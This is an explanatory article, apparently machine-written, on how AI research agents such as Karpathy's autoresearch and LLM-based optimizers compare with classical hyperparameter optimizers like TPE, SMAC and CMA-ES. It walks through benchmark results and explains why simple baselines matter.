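# Measuring AI research capability against classical black-box optimization baselines

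## Black-box optimizers, research agents and what a baseline is for

Black-box optimization is the search for inputs that give a good score when the only way to learn the score is to measure it. Tuning a machine-learning model is the usual example. An engineer picks a learning rate, a batch size and a number of layers, trains the model, measures its error on data kept out of training, and then tries other settings. Algorithms that choose the next settings automatically go back to the 1960s, and those that use no language model are called classical optimizers. A research agent is a newer kind of system in which a language model repeatedly designs experiments, has them run and reads the results, often rewriting the training code instead of adjusting numerical settings.

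How good such agents are matters well beyond tuning. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) describes the worry that an AI system that keeps improving its own code and training could outrun human control. An agent that improves a model overnight is not necessarily a step in that direction, because random search will usually improve a model overnight too, given enough tries. Before crediting an agent with research ability, an evaluator has to know what a baseline, meaning a simpler method, would have achieved with the same resources.

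### An expensive, noisy score

Here x is one complete choice of settings and f(x) is its score, where lower is better, as with an error rate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) lists properties that make the problem hard. The function f has no known structure to exploit. A measurement returns the score but no derivatives, so the searcher cannot follow a slope downhill. Each measurement also takes so long, or costs so much, that a search typically gets a few hundred at most. A trial is one measurement, and the budget is the number of trials available.

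Trials are also noisy. Training the same model twice from different random starting weights gives two slightly different scores, so a trial at x returns y = f(x) + ε, where ε is random noise. The usual measure of progress is the best score so far, the smallest y in the history. It can never get worse, so every method's curve looks like progress. It also tends to overstate performance, because the lowest of a hundred noisy measurements is probably one where the luck was good. A best score should therefore be reported with the number of trials used to reach it. Hansen (2016), in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, counts the measurements of f that a search uses and requires any measure of performance to consider that count together with the score reached.

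*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes every search method as a policy, a rule that takes the history of trials and returns a probability distribution over the next candidate x. Random search ignores the history, Bayesian methods fit statistics to it, and a language-model agent receives it as text. This shared notation makes clear that agents and optimizers are alternatives for the same task, but it also makes it easy to overlook that somebody has to decide which x a method may try. This set of options, called the search space, is fixed if somebody has listed the options in advance, say a dozen settings with a range for each, and open if the agent may rewrite the code.

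### How the classical optimizers choose

Random search, which draws every x independently from the search space, works better than it sounds. By definition, a random draw has a 0.05 probability of landing in the best 5 percent of the space, so n draws all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. For n = 59 that is 0.0485, which makes the chance of at least one hit just over 95 percent, whether there are three settings or thirty. Reaching the best 1 percent with the same confidence takes 299 draws. However, the guarantee is about rank within the space, not score. The best 5 percent of a badly chosen space may still be poor, and almost any draw will score well in a space that an expert has narrowed to sensible options.

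Bayesian optimization uses the results of earlier trials. A statistical model forecasts the score at every untried x, and a rule called the acquisition function uses those forecasts to choose the next x to try. The model is usually a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, it assigns a mean and a standard deviation to the score at every x. Its kernel sets how strongly the scores at two points correlate, with values close to 1 for near neighbours and close to 0 for distant points. Each measurement then updates the forecasts at every x by Bayes' rule.

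With a single noise-free measurement y₁ the arithmetic is short. Let m be the prior mean, s the prior deviation and ρ the correlation between the measured point and some new point. The forecast at the new point becomes

mean = m + ρ(y₁ − m), deviation = s√(1 − ρ²).

If m = 0.990, s = 0.010 and the measured score is 0.980, the forecast for a nearby point with ρ = 0.9 becomes 0.981, with a deviation of 0.0044. For a distant point with ρ = 0.1, the forecast becomes 0.989 and the deviation stays close to 0.010. With many measurements, the calculation uses vectors and matrices, but the deviations are still small near the data and large far from it.

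The most common acquisition function is expected improvement, and Frazier derives it from a thought experiment. Suppose one trial remains and the searcher must afterwards hand over the best point measured. A trial at x gains f\* − f(x) if that is positive, where f\* is the best score so far, and gains nothing otherwise. Nobody knows f(x) in advance, but the model supplies a bell curve for it with mean μ and deviation σ, so one can average the gain over that curve. *Parameter Optimization using high-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2020) gives the result for a score to be maximized, with an extra constant for adjusting how far the search exploits what it has found. Without the constant, and with the signs turned round for minimization, it reads

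EI(x) = (f\* − μ)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (f\* − μ)/σ.

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z. The first term is larger when the predicted score is better, and the second is larger when the prediction is more uncertain. In noisy problems, f\* must be defined explicitly. *On the convergence rate of noisy Bayesian Optimization with Expected Improvement* (2025) defines it as the lowest observed score, including any noise.

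One choice shows the formula at work. The best score so far is 0.980, and the model offers two candidates.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast mean μ | 0.979 | 0.982 |
| Deviation σ | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| z | 1.00 | −0.33 |
| Chance of beating 0.980 | 84% | 37% |
| Expected improvement | 0.0011 | 0.0015 |

For A the sum is 0.001 × 0.841 + 0.001 × 0.242, and for B it is −0.002 × 0.369 + 0.006 × 0.377. B has the higher expected improvement, even though its predicted score is worse than the best score so far. A will probably bring a tiny improvement, while B will probably bring none but could gain several times as much if it does improve the score. A rule that maximized the probability of improvement would choose A. Frazier points out that expected improvement is the best rule only when one trial remains. With more trials to come, a point might be worth measuring for what it would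 reveal about the rest of the space, and calculating the best choice exactly quickly becomes intractable.

Gaussian processes suit smooth problems with up to about twenty settings. Two widely used related methods, SMAC and the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE), use other models instead. SMAC predicts scores with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The survey *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) explains that a Gaussian process models the distribution of scores given the settings, while TPE models the distribution of settings given that the score was good or bad.

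*Tree-Structured Parzen Estimator* (Watanabe, 2023) describes the procedure. After some random trials, TPE sorts the history by score and splits it into a better and a worse group. In one of the original versions, the better group is the top 15 percent, capped at 25 trials. TPE fits a smooth density to each group, l(x) for the better and g(x) for the worse, draws a set of candidates from l, and runs the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x). It uses this ratio because, by Bayes' rule, if a share γ of trials counts as better, the probability that x belongs to the better group is γl/(γl + (1 − γ)g), which rises with l/g. With γ = 0.15, a ratio of 1 means a 15 percent chance and a ratio of 4 means 41 percent. TPE therefore maximizes a chance of improvement, measured against the score that divides the groups rather than the best score so far, and Watanabe accordingly describes it as inclined to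 search locally. "Tree-structured" refers to settings that exist only when another setting has a certain value, such as the dropout rate of a third layer in a network that may have only two.

CMA-ES comes from evolutionary computation and forecasts nothing. It works in rounds, drawing a batch of points each time from a bell-shaped distribution with three adjustable parts:

x = m + σ·N(0, C).

The mean m is the centre of the cloud, the step size σ its overall spread, and the covariance matrix C its shape and tilt. After scoring a batch, the algorithm moves m to a weighted average of the better points. It then blends the directions of the successful steps into C, so that the next cloud stretches along those directions. The step size depends on the recent path of the mean. Hansen reasons that σ should grow when successive moves point the same way, because fewer and longer steps would cover the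 same distance, and shrink when the moves cancel each other out. The algorithm uses only the ranking of scores within the batch, which makes it robust to rugged or badly scaled functions.

Successive halving saves compute by stopping weak trials early, not by choosing x better. For example, it can start with 64 configurations and train each for one minute. It then drops the worse half, trains the remaining 32 up to two minutes, and keeps halving the number of configurations and doubling the training time until a single configuration has trained for 64 minutes. If training can resume where it stopped, this takes 256 minutes in total, against 4,096 for training all 64 configurations to the end. The method works only if early scores predict late ones. A large model that learns slowly at first will be dropped in the first round, even if it would have finished ahead.

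### Agents that edit the training script

The best-known research agent of this kind is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a very small system released in March 2026. It gives a coding agent one graphics processor and three files. The first file prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second is the training script for a small language model, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture, optimizer, batch size and learning rates. The third is a page of plain-text instructions, which the human edits.

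The agent edits the script, trains the model for exactly five minutes of wall-clock time, and measures validation bits-per-byte, the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text. It keeps the change if the number has fallen, reverts to the previous version if not, and then starts again. This allows about twelve trials an hour, or a hundred a night. Bits-per-byte does not depend on the size of the model's vocabulary, and the fixed training time keeps trials comparable whatever the agent has changed. Karpathy acknowledges that the time limit also makes results specific to the machine that produced them. A faster chip fits more training into five minutes and may favour a different model.

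Under the instruction file in a fork of *autoresearch* for Apple computers, the agent first runs the unmodified script to get a score to beat. It logs every trial as kept, discarded or crashed, and it must not stop to ask whether to continue, since the human may be asleep. It must also weigh any lower score against the complexity of the code, which none of the classical optimizers does. An improvement of 0.001 that adds twenty lines of ugly code is probably not worth keeping, while the same improvement from deleting code definitely is.

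As an optimizer, autoresearch is a hill climb from a single point, with a language model proposing the steps. Like other hill climbers, it is vulnerable to noise. A change that does nothing has roughly an even chance of scoring below the one measurement it has to beat. If it does, it stays in the script, and the next change has to beat that lower score. The fork's instructions do advise rerunning marginal cases, because training speed varies by 3 to 5 percent between identical runs.

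The results still got attention. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) reports that Karpathy's starting configuration scored about 0.991 and that his agent reached roughly 0.978 in under a hundred trials. In a longer demonstration that Kahn reports, an agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. The same changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11 percent. The 11 percent figure is the most informative, because a lucky measurement on the small model would not have carried over to the larger one.

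Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the established practice of automating model design and tuning by search. He replied that neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that designs networks, was "totally useless by comparison" because his agent writes arbitrary code, learns from its previous experiments and has access to the internet. These claims can be tested, but not with a log of successful edits. A classical optimizer tuning a dozen numerical settings might have reached 0.978 just as fast, a possibility Ferreira and colleagues later examined by running nine search methods on Karpathy's script. The same language model might also have found the same edits with no memory of its earlier trials.

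The other family of systems is program search, also called code evolution, in which a language model writes candidate programs and an automatic scorer ranks them. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) describes the common pattern. The system starts from some program and repeatedly asks the model for an improved version, showing it earlier programs chosen for a mix of high scores and variety. It scores each new program and adds it to the pool. AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that improved several mathematical bounds, works broadly like this.

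A standard exercise is to pack 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A candidate program outputs a list of centres and radii, and a few lines of code can check that no circles overlap and add up the radii. The program may construct the packing directly, or it may contain an optimizer that searches for one. A single trial of a program search can therefore include thousands of steps of ordinary numerical search, so the number of trials alone can be a poor measure of how much searching took place.

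### Why comparisons need a baseline

Machine learning methods have repeatedly looked strong until someone compared them with a simple baseline. Gideoni and colleagues recall two cases from other subfields. In interpretability, several maps meant to show which image regions drove a network's decision resembled the output of an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. In work on training language models to reason, some gains came from the choice of model, because those models improved even when the rewards were random.

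The closest precedent for research agents is neural architecture search. By 2019 researchers had built elaborate controllers to search for good network designs, some of which needed a great deal of computation. Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019), ran random search on two standard benchmarks, one for language modelling and one for image classification. Random search that stopped weak candidates early did at least as well on both as ENAS, then a leading method. A second version, in which all candidate networks shared one set of trained weights to save time, did better still and set a new best result for architecture search on the language benchmark. The elaborate methods had found good designs, but after this comparison there was no longer a reason to credit the search algorithms for them.

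A year later, a competition produced the opposite result. Turner, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) report on the NeurIPS 2020 black-box optimization challenge in *Bayesian Optimization is Superior to Random Search for Machine Learning Hyperparameter Tuning*. Their motive was practical, since a survey of papers at two leading conferences had found that at least 80 percent tuned their settings but only 6 or 7 percent used anything beyond hand tuning, grid search or random search.

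Entrants submitted an optimizer as code, which ran without human involvement on 60 hidden tuning problems, each pairing a standard model with a real dataset and an error measure. Each problem came with a fixed search space. Each optimizer got 16 rounds of 8 suggestions, or 128 trials in all. The organizers hid even the parameter names, so nobody could use the fact that a parameter was, say, a learning rate. They scaled the results so that 0 matched a single random guess and 100 meant finding the best known settings every time.

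Random search scored 75.8, and Huawei's winning entry scored 93.5. To reach the winner's score, random search would have needed 15,512 trials instead of 128, about 121 times as many. Of 65 teams, 61 beat random search, and all of the top 20 used a statistical model of the score to choose their trials. This evidence is solid because the organizers repeated every search 30 times, and repeated those of the top 20 teams 100 times. Random search was also a fair baseline, since it drew each setting on a suitable scale, logarithmic where that made sense.

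The packages that the organizers ran with default options, which an evaluator in a hurry would probably use, did less well. A package built on TPE scored 82.4, which random search would need 3.7 times as many trials to match. CMA-ES scored 78.7, equivalent to 1.7 times as many. Turner and colleagues note that evolutionary methods generally need thousands of trials to compete, and they caution that their figures compare default settings and do not rank the packages themselves. The runner-up took half its suggestions from each of two free packages and scored 92.9, while the better of the two scored 88.9 alone. "We beat Bayesian optimization" can therefore mean quite different things, depending on which optimizer the evaluator used and whether they spent a few hours improving it.

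The two precedents are consistent. Architecture search in 2019 took place in spaces that experts had designed around networks already known to work, so a random draw was likely to be decent and a clever algorithm could add little. The 2020 problems had wide numerical ranges in which most draws were mediocre. The strength of random search depends on the space and the budget, so it has to be measured on each task.

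Baselines also differ in what they remove from the system under test, and therefore in what a comparison with them shows. The weakest baseline is the starting configuration. Beating it shows that the search found an improvement, which random search usually does too.

Giving a classical optimizer the same budget as the agent tests whether the language model is needed at all. If TPE reaches the same score in the same machine time, the agent's reading and reasoning gave it no advantage in score. The test is cleanest when both search the same fixed space. If the agent can rewrite the code, someone has to choose the optimizer's search space, and too narrow a space can decide the result in the agent's favor before the test is run.

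Independent sampling uses the model without the scaffold, the code that stores past attempts, selects among them and builds the next prompt. The evaluator asks the same model for a fresh solution many times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and keeps the best. Gideoni and colleagues add a variant that shows the model a few earlier programs, picked at random from those that ran without error, regardless of score. They count three adjustable settings in this variant and none in plain sampling, compared with tens in ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program-search system. If sampling does as well as the full system, the result is due to the model and the design of the scorer.

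Neither comparison shows whether an agent matches a person. The winner of the 2020 challenge was 121 times as efficient as random search, but nobody considered it a researcher. Comparing an agent with people requires a human baseline, with people working on the same task with the same computing budget. Human baselines are by far the most expensive to run, and the result depends on which people the evaluator hires and how much time they get.

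## The case that classical optimizers still win in a defined search space

Tuning a fixed list of settings is mostly a statistical problem. The optimizer has to use the scores of a few hundred tried configurations to work out which untried ones might score better. TPE, SMAC and CMA-ES are built only for this task. A language model can also read documentation and rewrite code, but those abilities help little once someone has listed the options. On this view, classical optimizers should win whenever the search space is fixed.

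The best evidence that classical optimizers still win in a defined search space comes from Ferreira and colleagues, who compared four of them with several kinds of language-model search on Karpathy's *autoresearch* script. They published the comparison in March 2026 and revised it in April.

### Nine methods on one training script

The comparison needed a fixed search space, which *autoresearch* does not provide. Ferreira and colleagues used a parser to collect every top-level variable in the training script that has a name in capital letters and a plain number or string as its value. The parser found 14 variables, which cover the number of layers, the width of the network and of its attention heads, two batch sizes, four learning rates, the weight decay, three settings for the learning-rate schedule, and a pattern that determines which layers attend only to nearby text.

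The team set the ranges by hand. For example, the number of layers could go from 4 to 24, where Karpathy's starting configuration has 8, and the learning rates could vary by factors of 40 to 200. Extracting the settings automatically stopped the team from picking ones that happen to suit an optimizer, but human judgment still shaped the search space because Karpathy had chosen which numbers to write as named constants.

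Each trial trained the small language model for five minutes on one Nvidia H200 chip, with memory capped at 80 gigabytes, about what Karpathy's own chip had. Every method got three runs, each with 24 hours of training time, enough for about 288 complete trials. All runs began at Karpathy's starting configuration, which scored about 0.991. Trials that ran out of memory failed in less than 30 seconds, and the team scored them 100. Real scores are close to 1, so this heavily penalized failures while still giving the statistical models a number to use.

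The four classical methods were TPE, SMAC, CMA-ES and random search. Two more were versions of LLAMBO, an earlier system that uses a language model inside Bayesian optimization. One version follows the original paper, and the other comes from OptunaHub, a public collection of optimizers. Another two were research agents modelled on Karpathy's. The 14-setting agent reads the history of trials and returns a value for each setting. The code-editing agent reads the history and the best script so far, and returns a complete new script. In the ninth method, Centaur, a language model overrides some of CMA-ES's proposals.

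Most of the language-model runs used the 27-billion-parameter and 0.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The code-editing agent also ran with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The 24 hours did not include the time the language models took to write their proposals.

| Method | Trials per run | Best bits-per-byte (mean ± deviation) | Out-of-memory failures | Gap to TPE, in standard errors |
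|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPE | 317 | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% | – |
| SMAC | 431 | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% | 0.6 |
| CMA-ES | 336 | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% | 0.7 |
| Random search | 568 | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% | 6.4 |
| LLAMBO, original design, Qwen 27B | 496 | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% | 3.6 |
| LLAMBO, OptunaHub, Qwen 27B | 629 | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% | 8.8 |
| 14-setting agent, Qwen 27B | 289 | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% | 12.3 |
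| 14-setting agent, Qwen 0.8B | 338 | 0.9908 ± 0.0002 | 16% | 12.7 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 0.8B | 369 | 0.9910 ± 0.0001 | 19% | 12.9 |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 324 | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% | 1.6 |
| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 308 | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% | 5.2 |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 302 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% | 0.1 |

The last column shows each method's distance from TPE divided by the standard error of that distance, √(s₁²/3 + s₂²/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two methods' standard deviations across their three runs. Values below about 2 could easily be due to chance. Three runs give only a rough estimate of s, so even a value of 3 or 4 deserves some caution.

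Among the methods limited to the 14 settings, TPE improved on the starting configuration by 0.0142, random search by 0.0037, and the agent with the larger Qwen model by 0.0006. Neither version of LLAMBO did measurably better than random search, although both used a language model with prior knowledge of hyperparameters such as the learning rate. The three model-based classical methods finished too close together to rank from three runs.

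In these runs, TPE and SMAC averaged 0.978 or slightly better without any language model, which matches the score Karpathy's own agent reached in under a hundred trials. Tuning 14 numbers is therefore enough to reach that score. But the comparison doesn't show that a classical optimizer gets there as fast, because TPE and SMAC had three to four times as many trials and ran on a different chip.

### Why the confined models fell behind

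Ferreira and colleagues attribute the classical optimizers' advantage mainly to how they handle out-of-memory failures. Many configurations in this space do not fit in the chip's memory, so a good optimizer has to find the boundary. TPE puts a failed trial in its worse group and CMA-ES ranks it last in the batch, so both searches move away from similar configurations, and both had low failure rates. The two LLAMBO versions failed about as often as random draws. The team concludes that small and mid-sized language models lose track of which regions fail, even with the whole history in the prompt.

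Several results in the same paper do not fit this account well. The OptunaHub version of LLAMBO hides failed trials from the part that predicts scores, so its 61 percent failure rate cannot show that a language model had information about the failures and did not use it. Only the version that follows the original LLAMBO paper tests that, and its 48 percent failure rate is somewhat below that of random search. SMAC failed on more than a third of its trials, yet its final score was within noise of TPE's. The 14-setting agent with Qwen 27B almost never failed, but it had the worst score of any method using that model.

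A crash also used up at most 30 seconds of a five-minute slot, which is why random search got through 568 trials. If 56 percent of those crashed, about 250 ran to the end, compared with about 282 for TPE. That difference of roughly a tenth is far too small to explain why random search found only a quarter of the improvement.

The distance each method moved between successful trials is a better clue. With every numerical setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average step was 1.38 for random search, about 1.2 for the two LLAMBO versions, about 0.4 for TPE and SMAC, and 0.06 for the 14-setting agent. LLAMBO kept jumping around almost as widely as random search, while the agent settled early in one narrow region and stayed there. Even the agent's improvement of 0.0006 might be luck, since it is the best of 289 noisy measurements of nearly the same configuration.

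The models went wrong in opposite directions, but in both cases past scores seem to have had little influence on the next proposal. This supports the team's broader claim that these models do not keep track of the search. A high failure rate is one symptom of this problem, but the 14-setting agent shows that the problem can occur without it.

### Whether code editing closes the gap

Ferreira and colleagues extend their conclusion to agents that are allowed to rewrite the script, although these agents are no longer in a defined search space. In their view, agents that edit code come closer to the classical optimizers but still fall short of them, and using a frontier model does not change that.

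How well a model edits code depends on its strength. Qwen 0.8B made no progress from the starting configuration, while the 27B version got two-thirds of the way to TPE's score. TPE and the other classical methods still reached a configuration about as good as the 27B model's in roughly a quarter of the time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, wrote scripts that crashed in 87 to 94 percent of trials, nearly always because of ordinary programming errors rather than lack of memory. It did about as well as Qwen 0.8B when it only had to fill in the 14 settings. Out-of-memory failures were also rarer with stronger models, falling from 19 percent for Qwen 0.8B to 3 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 5 percent for Opus 4.6.

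For Gemini 3.1 Pro the conclusion holds, since its three runs all landed close to 0.9826, well short of TPE. For Opus 4.6 it does not follow from the data. TPE averaged 0.9768 with a deviation of 0.0019, and the Opus code editor averaged 0.9770 with a deviation of 0.0027. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.0019²/3 + 0.0027²/3) ≈ 0.0019,

while the difference itself is 0.0002, about a tenth of that. The runs give no reason to rank one above the other.

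The results do not show that the two are equal either. Within two standard errors, the agent could be anywhere from 0.0040 worse to 0.0036 better, and either difference is about a quarter of TPE's total gain over the starting configuration. CMA-ES illustrates how much a single run can mislead. Its best run reached 0.9741, better than every pure method's average in the table, while its worst reached only 0.9829, behind the Gemini code editor's average.

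Ferreira and colleagues have since added more runs. By May 2026, their project page included five to eight runs per method, results for two newer Claude models, and a caveat about the original three runs. TPE now averages 0.9755 over eight runs, and the Opus 4.6 code editor averages 0.9753 over five. Their order has reversed, but the difference is still too small to be meaningful. Part of the change came from TPE's average, which shifted as the number of runs grew.

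The more surprising change is that the 14-setting agent now matches TPE inside the fixed space. The March paper had tested this agent only with small and mid-sized models. It averages 0.9757 with Opus 4.6 and 0.9752 with Opus 4.7, both level with TPE. As a code editor, however, the newer Opus 4.7 averaged 0.9790, well behind Opus 4.6.

The original claim therefore needs narrowing. Classical optimizers clearly beat small and mid-sized open-weight models that choose from the same 14 settings, but the best of them only ties with the strongest Claude models of spring 2026. TPE is still the better choice for someone who only wants a well-tuned network, because it gets the same score without a language model. The tie is more interesting to an evaluator, because a general-purpose model not built for numerical search has caught up with a specialized tool. But a tie also means that a good score on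 this task is not evidence of any research ability that TPE lacks.

All of these results come from one task, training a network of about 50 million parameters for five minutes. The main experiments also handicapped the language models, which limits any general conclusion. The team switched off Qwen's thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. None of the agents had tools or could look anything up, so the benchmark doesn't test Karpathy's point about internet access.

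The models are also dated, since the project's change log stops in May 2026, before the stronger models of the second half of the year came out. A rerun with those models would have to deal with leakage, because a model trained on the published results could have memorized which settings score well. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues have removed the raw logs of the language-model calls from the public repository and share them on request.

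More tasks of the same kind would also help, and *AgentHPOBench* (2026) provides a way to run them. It uses the code repositories of real research projects, gives the agent the logs and scores from the last experiment, and lets it choose the next configuration from a predefined space. The agent cannot change the code, so the benchmark isolates the skill at which classical methods are supposed to be better.

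### How well a language model forecasts scores

The *autoresearch* runs show which methods won, but they show little about which part of the job a language model does badly. To find out, the earlier *Reproducibility Study of Large Language Model Bayesian Optimization* (Rychert, Spagnolo and Posashkov, 2025) examined LLAMBO's parts separately. It rebuilt the system with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, in place of the original's GPT-3.5, and tested it on tuning problems that pair small public datasets, such as handwritten digits or wine measurements, with standard models such as random forests. The budget was five starting points and 25 further trials.

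Rychert and colleagues compared the language model's forecasts with those of SMAC's random forest and of a Gaussian process. SMAC's forecasts had the smallest errors. The Gaussian process was the best calibrated, meaning its stated ranges contained the true score about as often as they should. The language model was less accurate and less well calibrated when it had seen few trials, and it was overconfident, giving ranges that were too narrow and often missed the true score. This is a serious fault in an optimizer, because one that computes expected improvement with too small a σ will not sample promising but unfamiliar regions.

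The language model did well in other parts of the study. When it could read a description of the dataset and the names of the settings, it chose better starting points than random or evenly spaced designs. When the researchers removed the descriptions and names, its forecasts got worse. It also proposed better candidates on average than TPE's sampling step. The study broadly confirms the claims of the original LLAMBO paper, but it also shows that the model is poor at learning from the results of its trials, even though it can roughly identify where good settings tend to lie.

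This fits the *autoresearch* results, because the two studies had very different budgets. Knowing where to start helps a lot when there are only 30 trials. With 300, a statistical method has time to find the same region by itself and refine its estimate, and the language model's early advantage is long gone. The component tests do not prove this, since better starting points and better candidates do not necessarily produce a better final result.

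Rychert and colleagues' results also cast some doubt on the LLAMBO scores from *autoresearch*. They tried two smaller models, Gemma with 27 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Both often returned malformed answers, and their forecasts were unrelated to the measured scores. Only the 70-billion model worked reliably. Ferreira and colleagues used a 27-billion model and a much smaller one. Their 27-billion model belongs to a newer family, and parameter counts are a rough guide to capability at best, but LLAMBO's poor scores may be due as much to the size of the model as to the method.

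### Whether more settings hurt the language model

A related argument for classical optimizers is that a language model can get by on common sense and a few examples when tuning three or four settings, but not twenty. Twenty settings interact in ways that no manual describes, so tuning them requires estimating those interactions from data.

*Can Large Language Models Improve SE Active Learning via Warm-Starts?* (Senthilkumar and Menzies, 2025) reports this pattern across 49 software-engineering tasks. Most involve finding a good configuration for a program, such as a database or a video encoder, and some have two or more goals. Each task is a table of configurations with known results, so a trial means looking up a row. The language model proposed some initial configurations, known as a warm start, and a conventional method continued from there. These suggestions improved results on tasks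 with a small or moderate number of settings, but a Gaussian process gave the best start on tasks with many settings.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) quantified that result while planning a follow-up. With fewer than 6 settings, starting points from a language model reached the top rank every time, and with 6 to 11 they did so half the time. Above 11, performance collapsed, often falling below that of random sampling. They suspected the cause was a lack of training data, since few people publish good configurations for specialized software. The *autoresearch* space has 14 settings, slightly above that threshold, so the weak results of the Qwen models looked like another instance of the same limit.

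In March 2026, *From Brittle to Robust* reported that language models had overcome this limit, beating established methods on such tasks even when there are many settings. It also noted that in a review of 229 software-engineering papers that used language models, only 13 compared them with another approach.

A larger comparison in July was less one-sided. *Better Together, in the Right Order* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) tested seven methods on 105 tasks from the same collection, with 20 measurements per search and 20 repeats. The language model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. In one method it worked alone, proposing two configurations at a time based on those already tried and their scores. The classical optimizer was EZR, a very simple method that an earlier study had found stronger than TPE and SMAC on these tasks. EZR splits the measured configurations into a small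 group of the best and a group of the rest, then picks the untried configuration closest to the first group and farthest from the second.

The language model on its own was the best method or statistically indistinguishable from it on 75 percent of tasks, compared with 71 percent for EZR and 49 percent for random search. Srinivasan and Menzies say that their tests cannot really distinguish the language model from EZR. However, the language model used about 26,000 tokens and two and a half minutes per search, while EZR used no tokens and took 0.04 seconds.

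The follow-up, *What Should an LLM Know?* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026), appeared in November and tests the limit directly. Each search covered one of 49 tasks and had 24 measurements. Four went to random configurations and four to suggestions from GPT-OSS-120B, and a classical method like EZR chose the remaining 16. The table gives the number of tasks on which each method was in the best group.

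| Method | Under 6 settings (15 tasks) | 6 to 11 settings (17 tasks) | Over 11 settings (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model start, candidates checked | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Language-model start, plain prompt | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| EZR | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Random search | 8 | 9 | 6 |

Performance does not collapse above 11 settings, even with a plain prompt. In the best version, the language model first writes down rules for the domain, such as which values conflict, then checks each suggestion against them and repairs any that break them. The rules helped little without the checking. With rules alone, the model was in the best group on 12 of the 17 large tasks, about the same as with a plain prompt. Apparently the model can state a sensible constraint and then violate it when it has to fill in a long row of values.

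This is good evidence against a fixed limit at about a dozen settings, but weaker evidence that language models beat classical optimizers, because a classical method chose two-thirds of the measurements in the winning searches. The differences are also small, which a count of tasks doesn't show. On a scale from 0 (ideal on every goal) to 1 (the worst observed value on at least one goal), the average result over all 49 tasks was 0.186 for the checked version, 0.195 for EZR and 0.223 for random search. On the eight tasks that Srinivasan and Menzies also used in a study with human experts, EZR was in the best group on seven and the checked version on five.

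The set of classical optimizers had also changed. The 2025 study found that a Gaussian process did best on the large tasks, but the November comparison did not include one. Looking up results in a table also doesn't reproduce the main hazard of *autoresearch*, which is that runs crash, because a suggestion that matches no row is replaced by the nearest measured one.

The difference in budgets may explain much of the remaining disagreement. A search with 24 measurements over 20 settings has little data to learn from, so four sensible suggestions at the start make a large difference. The *autoresearch* runs had more than ten times as many trials. Nobody has yet run both sets of tasks with the same models at both budgets. Until somebody does, the case for classical optimizers is strongest for long searches over numerical settings, and weakest where each measurement takes so many resources that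 the search has to stop after a few dozen.

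## The case that agents gain by changing the search space

In all the results so far that favour classical optimizers, a person defined the search space first. A classical optimizer cannot start without one. People who expect more of research agents argue that defining the search space is a large part of research, and that a comparison within a fixed space leaves out the part where an agent could outperform an optimizer.

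A search space can include structural choices as well as numbers, as in neural architecture search. But a black-box optimizer cannot try an option that nobody included, such as a new loss term or a different algorithm. The case for agents therefore rests on the claims that they find such options and that these options produce the gains in score.

### A result with no settings to tune

The clearest examples come from mathematics. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and for decades nobody could lower the exponent. All-pairs shortest paths asks for the shortest distance between every two points in a network, and the textbook methods take about n³ steps. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponents to 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for all-pairs shortest paths.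 Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results with the proof checker Lean.

Earlier work had reduced both problems to computing about N²/√D of the N² entries in the product of an N × D matrix and a D × N matrix. Standard fast multiplication computes all N² entries. Computing only the needed entries one at a time is even slower, because each takes D steps, for a total of N²√D. The new algorithm starts from Coppersmith's 1982 multiplication method, which is based on an identity found by Schönhage, and skips operations that contribute only to unneeded entries. This brings the total slightly below N².

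TPE could not be applied here, because there is no list of settings to search and no score to measure. The exponent describes how the running time grows for ever larger inputs, so it has to be proved and can't be found by timing a program. Ignoring constant factors, the improvement from n² to n^1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps on an input of a billion numbers. Scoring candidates by whether they have a proof would not help either, because almost all of them would have none and get the same score.

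The closest thing to a baseline is the two authors' own earlier attempts. Alman and Vassilevska Williams, both leading experts, had already tried the same general approach with other identities, including a well-known set by Coppersmith and Winograd, and failed. The model's success is impressive, but this isn't a controlled comparison, because the experts and the model did not have the same budget.

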